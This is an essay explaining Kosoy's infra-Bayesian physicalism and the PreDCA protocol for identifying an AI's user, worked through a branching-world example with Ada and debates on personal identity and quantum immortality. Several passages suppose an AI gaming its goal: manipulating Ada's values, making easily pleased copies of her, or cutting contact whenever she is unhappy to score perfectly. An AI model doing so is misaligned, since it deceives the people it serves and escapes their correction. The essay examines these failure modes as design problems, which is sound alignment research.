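The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes recognizing people by what they compute. On this view, Ada is a program whose input is everything she has seen and heard and whose output is what she does next. An AI looking for her has to work out which programs the universe is running and which of them is its user. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy wrote with Alexander Appel, gives a mathematical method for finding the running programs. Kosoy's protocol PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) builds on it to identify the user. Neither needs someone to divide the quantum state into branches beforehand.

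### Beliefs judged by their worst case

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for learning agents that cannot assume their hypotheses include the true environment. An AI inside the universe can never assume this, because it cannot hold a full description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has a set of probability distributions instead of just one. It treats no distribution in the set as more likely than another, and it judges each plan by the distribution under which the plan does worst.

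Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3. Carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1, and getting soaked means a loss of 4. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.2, would expect to lose 0.8 without an umbrella and would leave it at home. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the highest probability, 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so it takes the umbrella. Uncertainty that cannot be given a probability is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

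Physicalist agents need Knightian uncertainty about mathematics and about their own future actions. Kosoy explains in the discussion under the original post that the method fails with ordinary probabilities, and that it then implies more or less every program is always running. You cannot meaningfully ask whether the universe has computed 2 + 2 if you are already certain of the answer.

### From physics to running programs

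The method starts with what Kosoy and Appel call computational universes. Each is a complete list of what every program outputs, correct or not, so 7 × 9 may be 63 in one and 42 in another. Let Γ be the set of these lists and Φ the set of possible physical universes. The agent begins with a joint belief Θ about both, which might include "if 7 × 9 is 63, this calculator will show 63."

The bridge transform adds a third item, α, the set of lists that physical events do not rule out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an April 2025 revision of the theory, explains α with the same multiplication. If every list in α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, something in the universe has computed it. If the lists give different answers, nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

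Formally, let θ be a distribution over triples (y, α, x), where y is the correct list and x is the physical universe. It belongs to the transformed belief if y is always a member of α and θ passes the following test for every rule s that maps lists to lists:

1. Replace each y by s(y).
2. Delete the cases in which s(y) is not in α.
3. Ignore α, and check that what remains belongs to the original belief Θ.

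In other words, the agent may swap the correct list for any other that physics leaves open without contradicting what it already believed.

Suppose a single program outputs Ada's yes-or-no answer to a question, and the only physical fact in the model is whether a certain window is lit. The window is lit with probability 0.9 if she would answer yes and 0.2 if she would answer no. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark", for a total of 0.3. Within that overlap, nothing physical depends on her answer, so the universe need not have computed it. The probability that the program is not running is therefore at most 0.3. This maximum would be 1 if the window had nothing to do with her answer, and 0 if the window were lit exactly when the answer was yes.

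The transform can establish that a program is running but not that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always turn up some small detail that depends on the program.

Kosoy and Appel define an agent's goals over y and α, not Φ, so an agent that replaces classical physics with quantum physics changes Φ but keeps the same goal. This is their answer to ontological crises. Kosoy notes that de Blanc's method of translating between models doesn't apply here, because quantum mechanics isn't the kind of system of states and transition probabilities that the method assumes. The approach also needs no separate bridge rule for each hypothesis, which is meant to remove one opportunity for the simulators that Christiano warned about.

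### From a running program to a user

PreDCA first has to decide which of the running programs are agents and what they want. Kosoy measures how well a program pursues a utility function U by comparing it with randomly chosen policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations:

g = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well by U)

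If only one random policy in 2⁴⁰ would protect forests as well as Ada does, her g for forest protection is 40. The protocol then subtracts the length in bits of the shortest description of the utility function U. If forest protection takes 30 bits to describe, it scores 10. A more elaborate utility function with a g of 45 and a description length of 40 bits scores 5, which makes it 32 times less probable as an account of what she wants. The subtraction also keeps objects such as tables from counting as agents, because a table perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly that table, but a goal that specific takes many bits to describe.

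One critic worried that the best-scoring goal for any person would be "do exactly what this brain does". That could happen if the random choice made every sequence of actions equally likely. Kosoy and Appel suggest favoring simple policies instead. A random policy then matches Ada's exactly with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for her behavior. The trivial goal has a g of at most about K and takes about K bits to describe, so it scores roughly zero.

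The AI next looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. The people who built the AI and the person who switched it on should qualify, along with many of their ancestors. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does cannot be a precursor, so the AI cannot create an easily pleased user for itself. PreDCA takes a snapshot of people's values, in the sense used for Ada, so it still uses their earlier values if the AI later changes them.

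The AI then classifies the precursors. If a hypothesis about the world contains a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis, because it probably describes a simulation run by somebody hostile. In the remaining hypotheses, the AI picks out the humans and acts on some combination of their utility functions.

To find the user among these people, Kosoy proposes a test based on cause and effect. It measures how much another agent's observations would reveal about a random action by the AI, which is the mutual information between the action and the observations, in bits. If the AI displays one of 256 symbols at random, Ada at the screen learns all 8 bits, while somebody across the room who sees only whether the screen is on learns none. The same calculation in reverse shows who can influence the AI. The AI's future causal cone contains everything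 it can affect after it starts, and its past cone for a later time t contains everything that can affect it by t. Ada sees the symbol and types a reply, so she is in both cones when t is only seconds after the start. A colleague who gets an email about the symbol and answers the next morning is in both only once t reaches a day. The user is the precursor who is in both cones for the smallest t.

The AI's sensors pick up very little of what goes on in Ada's nerves, so influence in that direction is harder to measure. Kosoy therefore also suggests fixing t in advance, at a value that only the user should meet, and choosing the agent with the highest mutual information.

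Kosoy names several weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. For example, if a hypothesis already implies that Ada builds the AI, then assuming she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation has no meaningful result. Considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave her choice open might fix this. The proposal also lacks a concrete plan for the classifier. Finally, once the AI is confident that it has identified its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

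### A quantum state with no list of branches

All of this depends on the bridge transform working in a quantum world. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies it to a toy agent that has only a policy and a memory tape. At each step the agent measures its environment, chooses an action, and writes the observation and the action on the tape. The action applies a fixed unitary operation to the environment. The agent and its environment together evolve unitarily, without collapse, so their state becomes a sum of terms with different tape contents.

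The physical part of the belief covers every observable, or every quantity one could in principle measure on the whole system. For each policy, the Born rule gives a separate probability distribution over the results of each observable. The belief includes every joint distribution that agrees with these, which is a natural choice because quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for incompatible observables.

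In the lamp example, measuring the color gives green with probability 0.9. A measurement that distinguishes the combinations |P⟩ and |M⟩ would give |P⟩ with probability 0.8. The belief includes every joint distribution consistent with these two probabilities, so "green and |P⟩" can have any probability from 0.7 to 0.8. The two measurements have equal standing, and nobody has to decide which one divides the world into branches. If physical results depend on what the agent would do after a given history, the universe is running the agent's program on that history, and a copy of the agent exists who has lived through it.

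The squared amplitudes are an assumption here, as in QACI. This approach doesn't use the arguments that try to derive them from something more basic.

### How likely is a copy to be missing?

Suppose a history has Born weight p. In a theory with collapse there is one world, and the history is absent from it with probability 1 − p. The bridge transform yields a set of distributions, so the comparable number is the highest probability of absence that the set allows. (The highest probability of presence would be uninformative. It is always 1, because an undetected copy might exist in some finer detail of the world.) Call this number M. The main theorem traps it between two functions of p:

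1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ M ≤ 1 − p

The upper limit comes from reading the tape. With probability p the tape shows the history and the action that followed, and that action could appear only if the agent's program had run.

The lower limit comes from comparing two policies that differ only in what the agent does after this history. The resulting quantum states are identical outside the history, which accounts for weight 1 − p, and perfectly distinguishable inside it, because the tapes record different actions. Their overlap is therefore 1 − p, so the probabilities they give for any measurement outcome can differ by at most √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(p(2 − p)). With the remaining probability, nothing needs to depend on what the agent would have done.

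| Born weight of the history | Probability of absence with collapse | Lowest M the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.134 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.564 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.955 |

Both limits approach 1 as the weight approaches 0, and approach 0 as the weight approaches 1. So very unlikely histories are nearly always absent and very likely ones are nearly always present, as in a theory with collapse. At intermediate weights, the two can differ a good deal.

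A single qubit, the simplest quantum system, is enough to show that they differ. The qubit starts with equal weights for 0 and 1, and the agent measures it, then takes one of two actions. With collapse, the agent fails to see 0 half the time. If the agent's policy is to take the first action whatever it sees, a particular measurement on the agent and qubit together gives "yes" with probability 2/3. If the agent would instead have taken the second action after seeing 0, the same measurement never gives "yes". So with probability at least 2/3, the result depends on what the agent does after seeing 0, and the copy who saw 0 exists. M is therefore at most 1/3. Its exact value is 0.134, the lowest the theorem allows.

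The same qubit also shows that two copies can exist together. In a single world, the agent that saw 0 and the agent that saw 1 cannot both exist, so the probability that at least one is missing is 1. Another measurement on the same system shows that this probability is at most 1/2. Adding the exact probability that each agent is missing, 0.134 in both cases, lowers the upper limit to about 0.27.

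In this unusual many-worlds theory, as Kosoy summarizes it, several copies of the agent can coexist but only some of the branches are real, according to a definite probability distribution. The theory also departs from ordinary quantum mechanics, in which a branch has the same weight as all its continuations combined. Here, the probability that the copy that saw green at noon exists may be higher than the probability that at least one of its possible afternoons does, as if some branches stopped.

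The extra copies come from measurements that nobody could perform on a person. Reading the tape gives the collapse answer of 1/2, and only a measurement that recombines the two versions of the agent gives less. The size of the effect may also depend on how simple the agent is. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* reports that as the number of available actions grows without limit, exact agreement with collapse seems to return, and the single-copy claim might return too. Nobody has proved either. If both hold, an agent with as many options as Ada might have almost no extra copies.

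### Agreement over long runs

Most of the differences disappear when the agent's losses add up over many steps. For any policy, the physicalist agent's expected loss is at most the loss that a believer in collapse would calculate. In the long run, the lowest achievable loss per step is the same on both views, and a policy that is nearly optimal on one view is nearly optimal on the other.

The theorem for the losses requires the observations to be finite in number and complete, so that each one leaves the environment in a single definite state. The agent must also be able to get from any of these states to any other with positive probability. Otherwise, the first observation can determine all later losses. Suppose an agent that sees 0 never loses again, while one that sees 1 loses a point at every step. A believer in collapse expects to lose half the points, but the physicalist agent expects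 to lose at most a third, however long the run.

The physicalist agent does better because of the rule Kosoy and Appel suggest for a selfish agent with several copies, under which the best-off copy determines the loss. The agent therefore incurs a loss only if the copy that saw 0 is missing. The optimal policies still agree here, since neither agent can change an observation it has already made, but the physicalist agent gives the lucky branch more than its Born weight.

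### Wigner and his friend

In ordinary life, decoherence makes the two ways of calculating give nearly the same results. The physicist Eugene Wigner described a situation without decoherence. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle whose spin is equally likely to be up or down. Wigner then measures the whole laboratory from outside, including the friend. If nothing has collapsed, the laboratory is in a superposition of "up, and the friend saw up" and "down, and the friend saw down". Wigner can choose a measurement that is certain to find this superposition, but that would find it only half the time if the friend's observation had collapsed the state.

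Suppose the friend chooses between two actions, A and B, and the loss from each depends only on Wigner's result. After A, Wigner finds either the expected superposition, for a loss of 0, or the opposite one, with a minus sign in place of the plus, for a loss of 10. After B, the loss is 1 whatever he finds.

A friend who believes in collapse expects an average loss of 5 from A and chooses B. A friend who expects unitary evolution knows that A causes no loss and chooses A. The physicalist agent also chooses A, because Wigner's harmless result is certain to occur.

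A commenter objected that Wigner and the friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, never about what either of them measured. That seems right about the friend's result, but the two theories predict different frequencies for Wigner's result, and in this example a wrong prediction has bad consequences. The experiment is infeasible with a human friend, because Wigner would have to control every particle in the laboratory. The case still matters, mainly because a rule for choosing under unitary evolution should give a definite answer here, and this rule does.

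### What the pointer would find in Ada's world

Nobody has applied PreDCA to a branching world in detail, so what follows is inferred from the definitions.

A program that runs on the same input in many branches counts once. The total Born weight of those branches limits how likely the program is to be missing. The result, like an average by Born weight, therefore doesn't depend on how finely the state is divided. Planted copies of Ada's state of mind would raise her weight under UDASSA, but they add nothing here. A simulator can still feed her program inputs that the real Ada never received, which is one reason PreDCA tries to discard hypotheses with hostile precursors.

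Once the two Adas have seen different colors, they are one program with two inputs. Suppose the same AI code starts up in both branches two years after the lamp. If the precursor test treats the Ada at the hospital as a separate agent, she is not a precursor, because the code would have run at the forest station whatever she did. The same is true of the Ada at the forest station. If the test treats Ada as one program whose policy covers both colors, she passes, because her policy could have been to refuse to switch on the AI in either case. But then the AI has to infer a single utility function that accounts for both her life at the hospital and her life at the forest station.

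The causal test has a similar problem. At startup the AI has received the same inputs in both branches, so if we suppose that it displays a random symbol, both screens change, and both Adas are equally near. After it reads the logbook, the AI that has seen "red" exists only in the red branch. The other Ada's observations then carry no information about what it does, and only the Ada in front of it passes the test. This would be a sensible way to tie the AI to its own branch, but it works only after startup, and PreDCA uses the user's values from before startup.

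The lamp is also the kind of early, irreversible split where the physicalist agent departs from Born weights. Suppose a bet made before noon loses 0 if the lamp turns red and 10 if it turns green, while a safe option loses 7 either way. By Born weights, the bet's average loss is 9, so the safe option is better. Under the best-off rule, the bet's loss is 10 times the highest probability that the red copy is missing, which is 0.564 in the two-action model. This gives a loss of 5.64, so the agent takes the bet. An AI that reasoned this way on Ada's behalf would accept a larger loss in nine tenths of the world, by Born weight, to avoid a loss in the other tenth.

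### Why nothing may have negative value

The best-off rule satisfies the original theory's monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent's loss never increase because the universe runs more programs. In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Its loss has to be highest when it has neither experience and lowest when it has both. It may prefer one room to the other, but it cannot regard either as worse than being in neither.

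The principle holds because the bridge transform is one-sided. Any program might be running somewhere in the unmodelled detail, and an agent that judges by the worst case has to allow for that. If some program were bad enough, the agent would already assume it was running, so running it again would add nothing to the loss.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the consequences are strange. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and another copy of itself can never be bad. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating a separate world full of misery can never make things worse overall, even though people can clearly imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

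They offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an addition to describe us. Something may be wrong with the mathematics. People who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps we should accept the consequences.

The principle also limits what one could build with such agents. Some safety proposals have two AIs debate, with one losing exactly what the other gains. If running more programs can't increase either agent's loss, and each loss is the negative of the other, then running more programs can't change either loss. Kosoy concludes that physicalist agents suit protocols like PreDCA, which learn a person's values, and make most other protocols much less safe.

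### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, a critic of infra-Bayesianism, argues that the problem has a more basic source than physicalism. His argument assumes that torturing two perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way is less than twice as bad as torturing one, and that each further copy adds less than the one before. Many people find this plausible, and physicalism includes a strong version of it because it counts identical computations only once.

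The agent would accept a deal in which it creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. It assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks. It therefore assumes that countless copies of this very torture are already going on there, so one more hardly matters. It also assumes that nobody in there is getting this ice cream, so the ice cream adds something new.

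Matolcsi considers this a serious flaw in infra-Bayesianism itself. A large universe creates puzzles for every theory that adds up good and bad, but an ordinary agent has no reason to think the unseen parts contain more bad than good. Letting every copy count in full would avoid the problem but require rebuilding physicalism.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. The theory assumes this because hypotheses then behave well mathematically when an agent moves to a more detailed picture of the world. Kosoy conjectures that this is important for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. She also said that she was proposing research directions, not calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on the first assumptions that came to mind. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy has at times suggested that an AI following the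 principle would cause little suffering, because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly rejects that argument, which looks weak as a safeguard because it works only when happiness and suffering compete for resources.

### The revised theory and the state of the work

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle, using mathematics that Kosoy worked out. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the old result and keeps only the distributions in which α is as large as possible. In effect, the agent assumes that a program is not running unless physics requires it to be. An agent can then count a computation as bad and try to prevent it, and a selfish agent with several copies can care about all of them, not only the best-off one.

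The original post mentioned this idea as an easy way out but expected it to harm learning. It does have a drawback, which appears in a world with only one possible physical state and a program with two possible outputs. While the agent has no idea which output is correct, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns the correct output, the transform implies that the program is running, although nothing physical has changed. In the old version, more information could only rule possibilities out. Kosoy also thinks that the old principle was right about what agents can learn, because they can learn that a program is running but can never learn with confidence that it isn't.

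For Ada, the revision means an AI could care about harm to either copy. How much weight each copy would get is unknown, because the quantum theorems use the old transform. In a review posted under *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy calls the quantum work a milestone but says someone needs to recheck it for the new version. The toy model also assumes what a pointer has to find, because it divides the universe into agent and environment from the start and stipulates how the agent's policy affects the physics. In a realistic world-model, that connection would have to come from an account of how the agent arose, and nobody has formalized such an account.

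As of 2026, PreDCA has no working version and no proof that it would work. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview, renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and called it a hypothesized protocol. The 2025 revision identifies the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents as the largest remaining gap. A proof of safety would need that theory's regret bounds, which limit how much an agent can lose while it is still learning. Kosoy's recent publications are mostly about regret bounds and learning for simpler agents. The work has few people and little money. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for a grant to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, but the request raised no money.

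Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on some descendant of the protocol, under two conditions. First, the theory would have to be far more developed, with its assumptions checked against other sciences and tested in scaled-down models. Second, waiting longer would have to be infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

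## Which copies count as the same person

Suppose the designer finishes writing the AI's goal at nine on the morning of the lamp. The goal tells the AI to do what Ada wants, and only one woman fits that name then. When the AI starts up two years later, two women remember being her. Philosophers argued about such cases long before many of them took an interest in branching physics, often by imagining a surgeon who puts the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies. They disagree about whom a name refers to when it was given before the split, and their answers lead to different rules for the pointer.

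### Whom the name referred to at nine o'clock

The philosopher Derek Parfit's argument starts from the fact that identity is transitive. If the Ada of nine o'clock is the same person as the Ada who saw green and also the same person as the Ada who saw red, those two must be the same person. But they live apart and make separate decisions, so the earlier Ada can be identical to at most one of them. *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Lu, 2022) explains the next step in the argument, which is that only a trivial difference between the two could decide which one, and nothing important can depend on a trivial difference. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity, such as continuity of memory and character, is what matters rather than identity, and both later Adas have that continuity with the earlier one.

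David Lewis wanted to keep identity as we ordinarily understand it. He held that a person is a whole life made up of momentary stages, and that two people can share some of those stages, as two roads can share a stretch of asphalt. On this view, there were already two Adas at nine o'clock, one whose life leads to the forest station and one whose life leads to the hospital. They shared a body and every thought until noon.

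In Theodore Sider's stage theory, a person is a momentary stage that has counterparts at other times. Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, applies this to quantum measurements. The Ada of nine o'clock *will be* the Ada who saw green and *will be* the Ada who saw red, but she is not identical to either and does not become a pair of people. One odd consequence of the theory is that nobody in prison is the same person as the one who committed the crime. Tappenden replies that the prisoner still *was* that person, which could be enough to justify the sentence.

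Alastair Wilson identifies branches with possible worlds and denies that Ada splits. In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Wilson (2013) defends diverging worlds, which are exactly alike until noon but separate from the start, so each Ada exists in only one of them. He accepts that the mathematics fits both splitting and divergence. The term for "lamps off at eleven" could stand for a single event that both histories share, or for a type of event that happens once in each. He prefers divergence because shared events make it hard to say whether a statement about the future is true.

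### A choice instead of a hidden fact

*Branching and Uncertainty* (Saunders and Wallace, 2008) uses Lewis's overlapping persons to explain how Ada can be uncertain about the lamp when she knows that both colors will occur. She does not know which branch is hers. If she says "I will see green" at nine o'clock, two people say it through the same mouth, and only one of them is right. In *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (Saunders, 2016), "person" means a part of one particular branch, and a statement made in a branch is true if it holds in that branch. Saunders argues that if we live in a branching universe, we always have, so the right account of words like "uncertain" is the one that makes most of what people ordinarily say true.

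The philosopher Peter Lewis objected that anyone who points at Ada before noon is pointing at both women, so "she" cannot pick out one of them. The logicians Belnap and Müller, in *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*, complain that they could not find an exact statement of Saunders and Wallace's semantic rules anywhere. They also prefer to say that Ada's possible life histories branch, rather than Ada herself.

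Lu has a more basic objection: there is nothing for Ada to be ignorant of. At nine o'clock, one physical brain is thinking one thought. Whether the thought belongs to the future forest Ada or the future hospital Ada depends only on which later stages we group it with. If there were a further fact about this, two physically identical universes could differ in which woman was which. Lu argues that Wilson's diverging worlds have the same problem. Wallace now thinks it is not obvious that there is a fact of the matter, because splitting worlds and overlapping worlds may be two descriptions of the same thing.

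Treating the way we count people as a choice is a problem for a theory of probability, since you cannot be uncertain about something that is only a choice. It is less of a problem for a designer, who can write the choice into the AI's goal. If the goal is on a disk at nine o'clock, by Saunders's rule the disk holds two goals, each about the Ada of its own branch. On stage theory it holds one goal, about the woman who existed at nine. The physics is the same either way, so an AI with perfect knowledge of physics could not work out which one the designer meant.

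### Baxter's account of future records

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, tries to explain the uncertainty without any theory of how persons persist. One present observer has several later continuations. Each is connected to her by the same causal and psychological links that would connect her to her one later self if the state collapsed. Call the later Adas O₁ and O₂, and let X be the color that each one has on record:

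X(O₁) = green, X(O₂) = red

Baxter then adds the Born rule as a postulate, so X is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. These probabilities concern the record local to a later observer, not whether a record exists somewhere, since both records certainly will. Baxter compares this to dealing the four aces to four players. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a one in four chance.

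The comparison is imperfect because the players are already separate people before the deal. The philosopher Jeffrey Barrett argued that if Ada regards both later women as her future selves, she should give each color a probability of one. Baxter answers that this is the probability that some continuation of Ada will see green, which is a different event from X being green. English has no pronoun for one person with several futures, so Baxter invents "we-I".

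The physicist Lev Vaidman instead places the uncertainty after the split. An Ada who keeps her eyes shut for a minute after noon does not know the color beside her. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) mentions the philosopher David Albert's criticism that this uncertainty comes "too late in the game". The uncertainty does suit an AI that has just started up and has not read the logbook, but the designer is writing at nine o'clock, before anyone can have it.

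If Baxter is right, the AI can predict what Ada's continuations will record without deciding who is identical to whom. Choosing whom to serve is harder. Baxter's model lists the later Adas and gives a probability for each record, but the AI's goal must still specify which of those Adas' wishes count.

### Using Ada as she was before the split

None of these philosophers was writing about an AI's goals, so the rules below are inferences from their views. Stage theory suggests using a snapshot of Ada's values. If "Ada" refers to the woman who existed at nine o'clock, the AI should use the values she had then. As with a recording that ends before noon, both branches share those values, and an AI that starts up later cannot manipulate her.

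Even a snapshot has to come from a particular branch. Ada's life had been branching since she was born, so there were many Adas at nine o'clock that morning, including some who had never heard of the lamp. The designer still needs a record, such as a letter she had just written, to identify which of them to use.

The bigger problem is that a snapshot goes out of date. If the hospital Ada has spent two years watching patients die for lack of a drug, the AI ignores whatever she learned from it. The snapshot may also leave open the question that divides the later Adas, because someone who let a lamp choose between a forest and a hospital probably had no firm view about which matters more.

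Asking what the Ada of nine o'clock would have wanted if she had known everything that happened since can still give two answers, because different things happened in the two branches. Updating the snapshot can split it just as living through those two years split her. If she is told about the forest station, she may come to agree with one of her later selves, and if she is told about the ward, she may agree with the other.

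### Following all her descendants

Parfit's continuity and Lewis's overlapping lives both suggest counting as Ada everyone who grew out of her nine o'clock self. This lets her learn and change her mind, but it sets no limit on how far she can change. In Wallace's account, which Lu quotes, a pattern persists when the earlier pattern largely causes the later one through a continuous series of gradual changes. Such changes can add up to a complete one. If Ada kept 95 percent of her convictions each year and never returned to one she had dropped, she would have only 13 percent of them after forty years, although no single year's change would look unusual.

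Ordinary aging has this effect in a single world too. Branching adds variety, because for almost any desire, some descendant of Ada will have it. Saunders runs into the same difficulty with the word "might". If something might happen whenever it happens in some future branch, then almost anything might happen, so Saunders counts only branches whose weight is not negligible. An AI that needed the consent of every descendant could never act, but if its goal averaged over Ada's descendants by weight, the strangest ones would have little effect on it.

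### Serving the copy in contact with the AI

Under both Saunders's rule and Wilson's view, "Ada" means the Ada in the branch where the word occurs. The natural version of this for an AI is to serve the copy it is in causal contact with. Decoherence then selects that copy, as it does with ordinary feedback, so the goal doesn't need an exact definition of a branch.

Contact doesn't prove that Ada is at the other end, because a thief could have her password or a program could imitate her messages. The designer can require that the person in contact also be a descendant of the Ada of nine o'clock, which would exclude the thief. It would not clearly exclude a computer copy made from a scan of her brain, because the copy has her memories and got them from her. An AI that could make such copies might create the easily pleased user that PreDCA's precursor test is meant to exclude.

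The AI could also cheat without making copies, by cutting the connection whenever Ada is unhappy with its work. Every Ada still in contact with it would then be satisfied, so the AI would get a perfect score if its goal were based only on their satisfaction. To prevent this, the goal has to specify, before the AI acts, which woman counts, and still include her if contact ends.

### Requiring that she still be similar

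Parfit's view also allows for degrees, since a later person can have more or less of the earlier one's memories and character. The designer could therefore count only descendants similar enough to the Ada of nine o'clock. This would limit the drift, but the AI would need a threshold for similarity. Suppose Ada answered a hundred questions about her values that morning, and two years later the forest Ada repeats 84 of those answers and the hospital Ada repeats 79. With a threshold of 80, the AI in the red branch has nobody to serve, even though the Ada there misses the threshold by only one answer.

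*Some Worlds of Quantum Theory* argues that defenders of many worlds can manage with vague and approximate criteria for when something persists. As with the boundaries between branches, such criteria may be enough to describe the world, but an AI couldn't use them to decide a borderline case. Counting each woman in proportion to her score would remove the sharp cutoff, but the result would still depend on which hundred questions the designer picked.

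The designer also has to decide what the rule should compare. If it compares values, it favors the copies whose values have changed least from Ada's, and a strict threshold amounts to using a snapshot of her values again. If it compares memories of life before the lamp, both women easily count as Ada, but so does a descendant who has become cruel.

The rules have different enough faults that they can partly correct each other. A snapshot could identify Ada, contact could select her descendant in the AI's branch, and her wishes at nine o'clock could limit how much the AI should follow later changes in her values. Many people would want an AI to respect changes that come from what they learn from experience, but not those caused by a brain injury or a manipulator. This combination still assumes that she had wishes about such changes and that she is alive to be in contact with the AI.

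### Branches where Ada has died

Suppose a chance event in the atmosphere determines whether a flood reaches the forest station, and the flood kills Ada in two thirds of the green branch. She is then dead in branches with a total weight of 0.6, alive at the station in branches with weight 0.3, and alive at the hospital in branches with weight 0.1.

A snapshot still works in all of these branches. At nine o'clock Ada cared about what would happen to her sister, and the AI can act on that whether or not Ada is alive. Where Ada has died, neither the contact rule nor a rule that follows her descendants' current wishes gives an answer.

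Leaving out the branches where Ada is dead and rescaling the rest is dangerous when the AI uses the new weights to compare plans, because the plans themselves affect who is alive. Rescaling would give the forest Ada a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the hospital Ada 0.25. These weights are harmless if the AI is only estimating where a living Ada is likely to be.

Suppose the AI can choose between two treatments for Ada. After the safe one, she lives in every branch, and her life scores 9 out of 10. After the risky one, she lives in branches with a total weight of 0.01, where her life scores 10, and dies at once in all the others. If a branch in which she dies scores 0, the risky treatment averages 0.1. If the AI counts only living copies and rescales their weights, the risky treatment averages 10, and the AI chooses it.

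An AI could make the same mistake in a universe with a single world if it ignored every outcome in which Ada dies. It would make the same choice, using probabilities in place of weights. The many-worlds interpretation adds an argument that the choice might not be a mistake.

### Quantum immortality

The physicist Euan Squires described a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the player dies instantly. One branch always contains a living player, and nobody experiences being dead, so the player should supposedly expect to survive every round, an idea called quantum immortality. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) traces this idea to the assumptions that the universe is very large, whether or not for quantum reasons, and that a copy of you counts as you.

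The physicist Max Tegmark accepts the reasoning, while the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher David Papineau, and Wallace reject it. O'Brien (2025) argues in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that rejecting it has unavoidable drawbacks.

Papineau calls the error "premature renormalisation". After a round in which survival had a weight of one half, the survivor can be certain of having survived. The mistake is to apply that certainty before the round, when the player's chance of surviving was one half. O'Brien replies that this assumes the weights are already the player's probabilities, which is the point in dispute. "What should I expect?" can mean "What will happen?", and the Born rule answers that question. It can also mean "What will my successors experience, given that I have some?" Similarly, someone who asks what home they could give a child, if they had one, can ignore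 the futures in which they remain childless.

Wallace objects that if we need not expect death because nobody can experience it, we need not expect it in a single world either. O'Brien answers that we are guaranteed a living successor only if there are many worlds. Carroll points out that the branches in which we die are as much a part of our future as the others, and that a survivor's good fortune does not compensate the versions who died. O'Brien treats this as an intuition about what to value, which others may not share.

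By this argument, someone who still wants to call the player irrational has two options. They can adopt Lewis's overlapping persons and add a hidden fact about which of them you are, so that you may have been one of the doomed players all along. Or they can hold, as a basic truth about rationality, that people must care about branches they are not in. Neither option suits Carroll and Wallace, who want a theory with little in it besides the quantum state. If they reject both, they have to admit that no fact settles whether the player is irrational.

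A related dispute is whether surviving many rounds would support the many-worlds interpretation. Papineau denies that it would, because the survivor learns "I survived", which is no more likely on that interpretation than on any other. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* compares this to the philosopher Roger White's argument that a multiverse cannot explain why our universe has physical constants that permit life. According to O'Brien, either both arguments are sound or neither is, so Papineau's position would also rule out the multiverse explanation, which Carroll, Wallace and Papineau himself have all found viable.

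O'Brien's positive case for quantum immortality is weaker. He imagines a society that has survived for decades even though, according to its best physics, its reactors should have destroyed everything within minutes. He predicts that people there would stop being afraid and come to expect survival. He suggests that if no objective fact settles the question, we may prefer the attitude that people can live with. But this test uses only the survivors' attitudes, and the two sides disagree about whether only survivors count. O'Brien acknowledges that critics could call these people freak observers with misleading evidence.

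His argument also covers only deaths at the instant of branching. If there is a delay, as there usually is with floods and illnesses, the player may already be in a doomed branch without knowing it, and so has no reason to be certain of surviving.

### Why a designer can refuse more cheaply

The problems that O'Brien describes arise for people who claim that every rational agent must count the branches in which it dies. A designer can avoid that claim and give the AI a goal that counts every branch, including those without a living Ada. An AI with this goal would choose the safe treatment whatever the truth about personal identity. This is compatible with O'Brien's version of quantum immortality, which covers only the value people get from their own experiences and leaves out things they care about regardless, such as the grief of those they leave behind. Ada's sister is still alive in the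 branches where Ada has drowned, and the AI can still help her.

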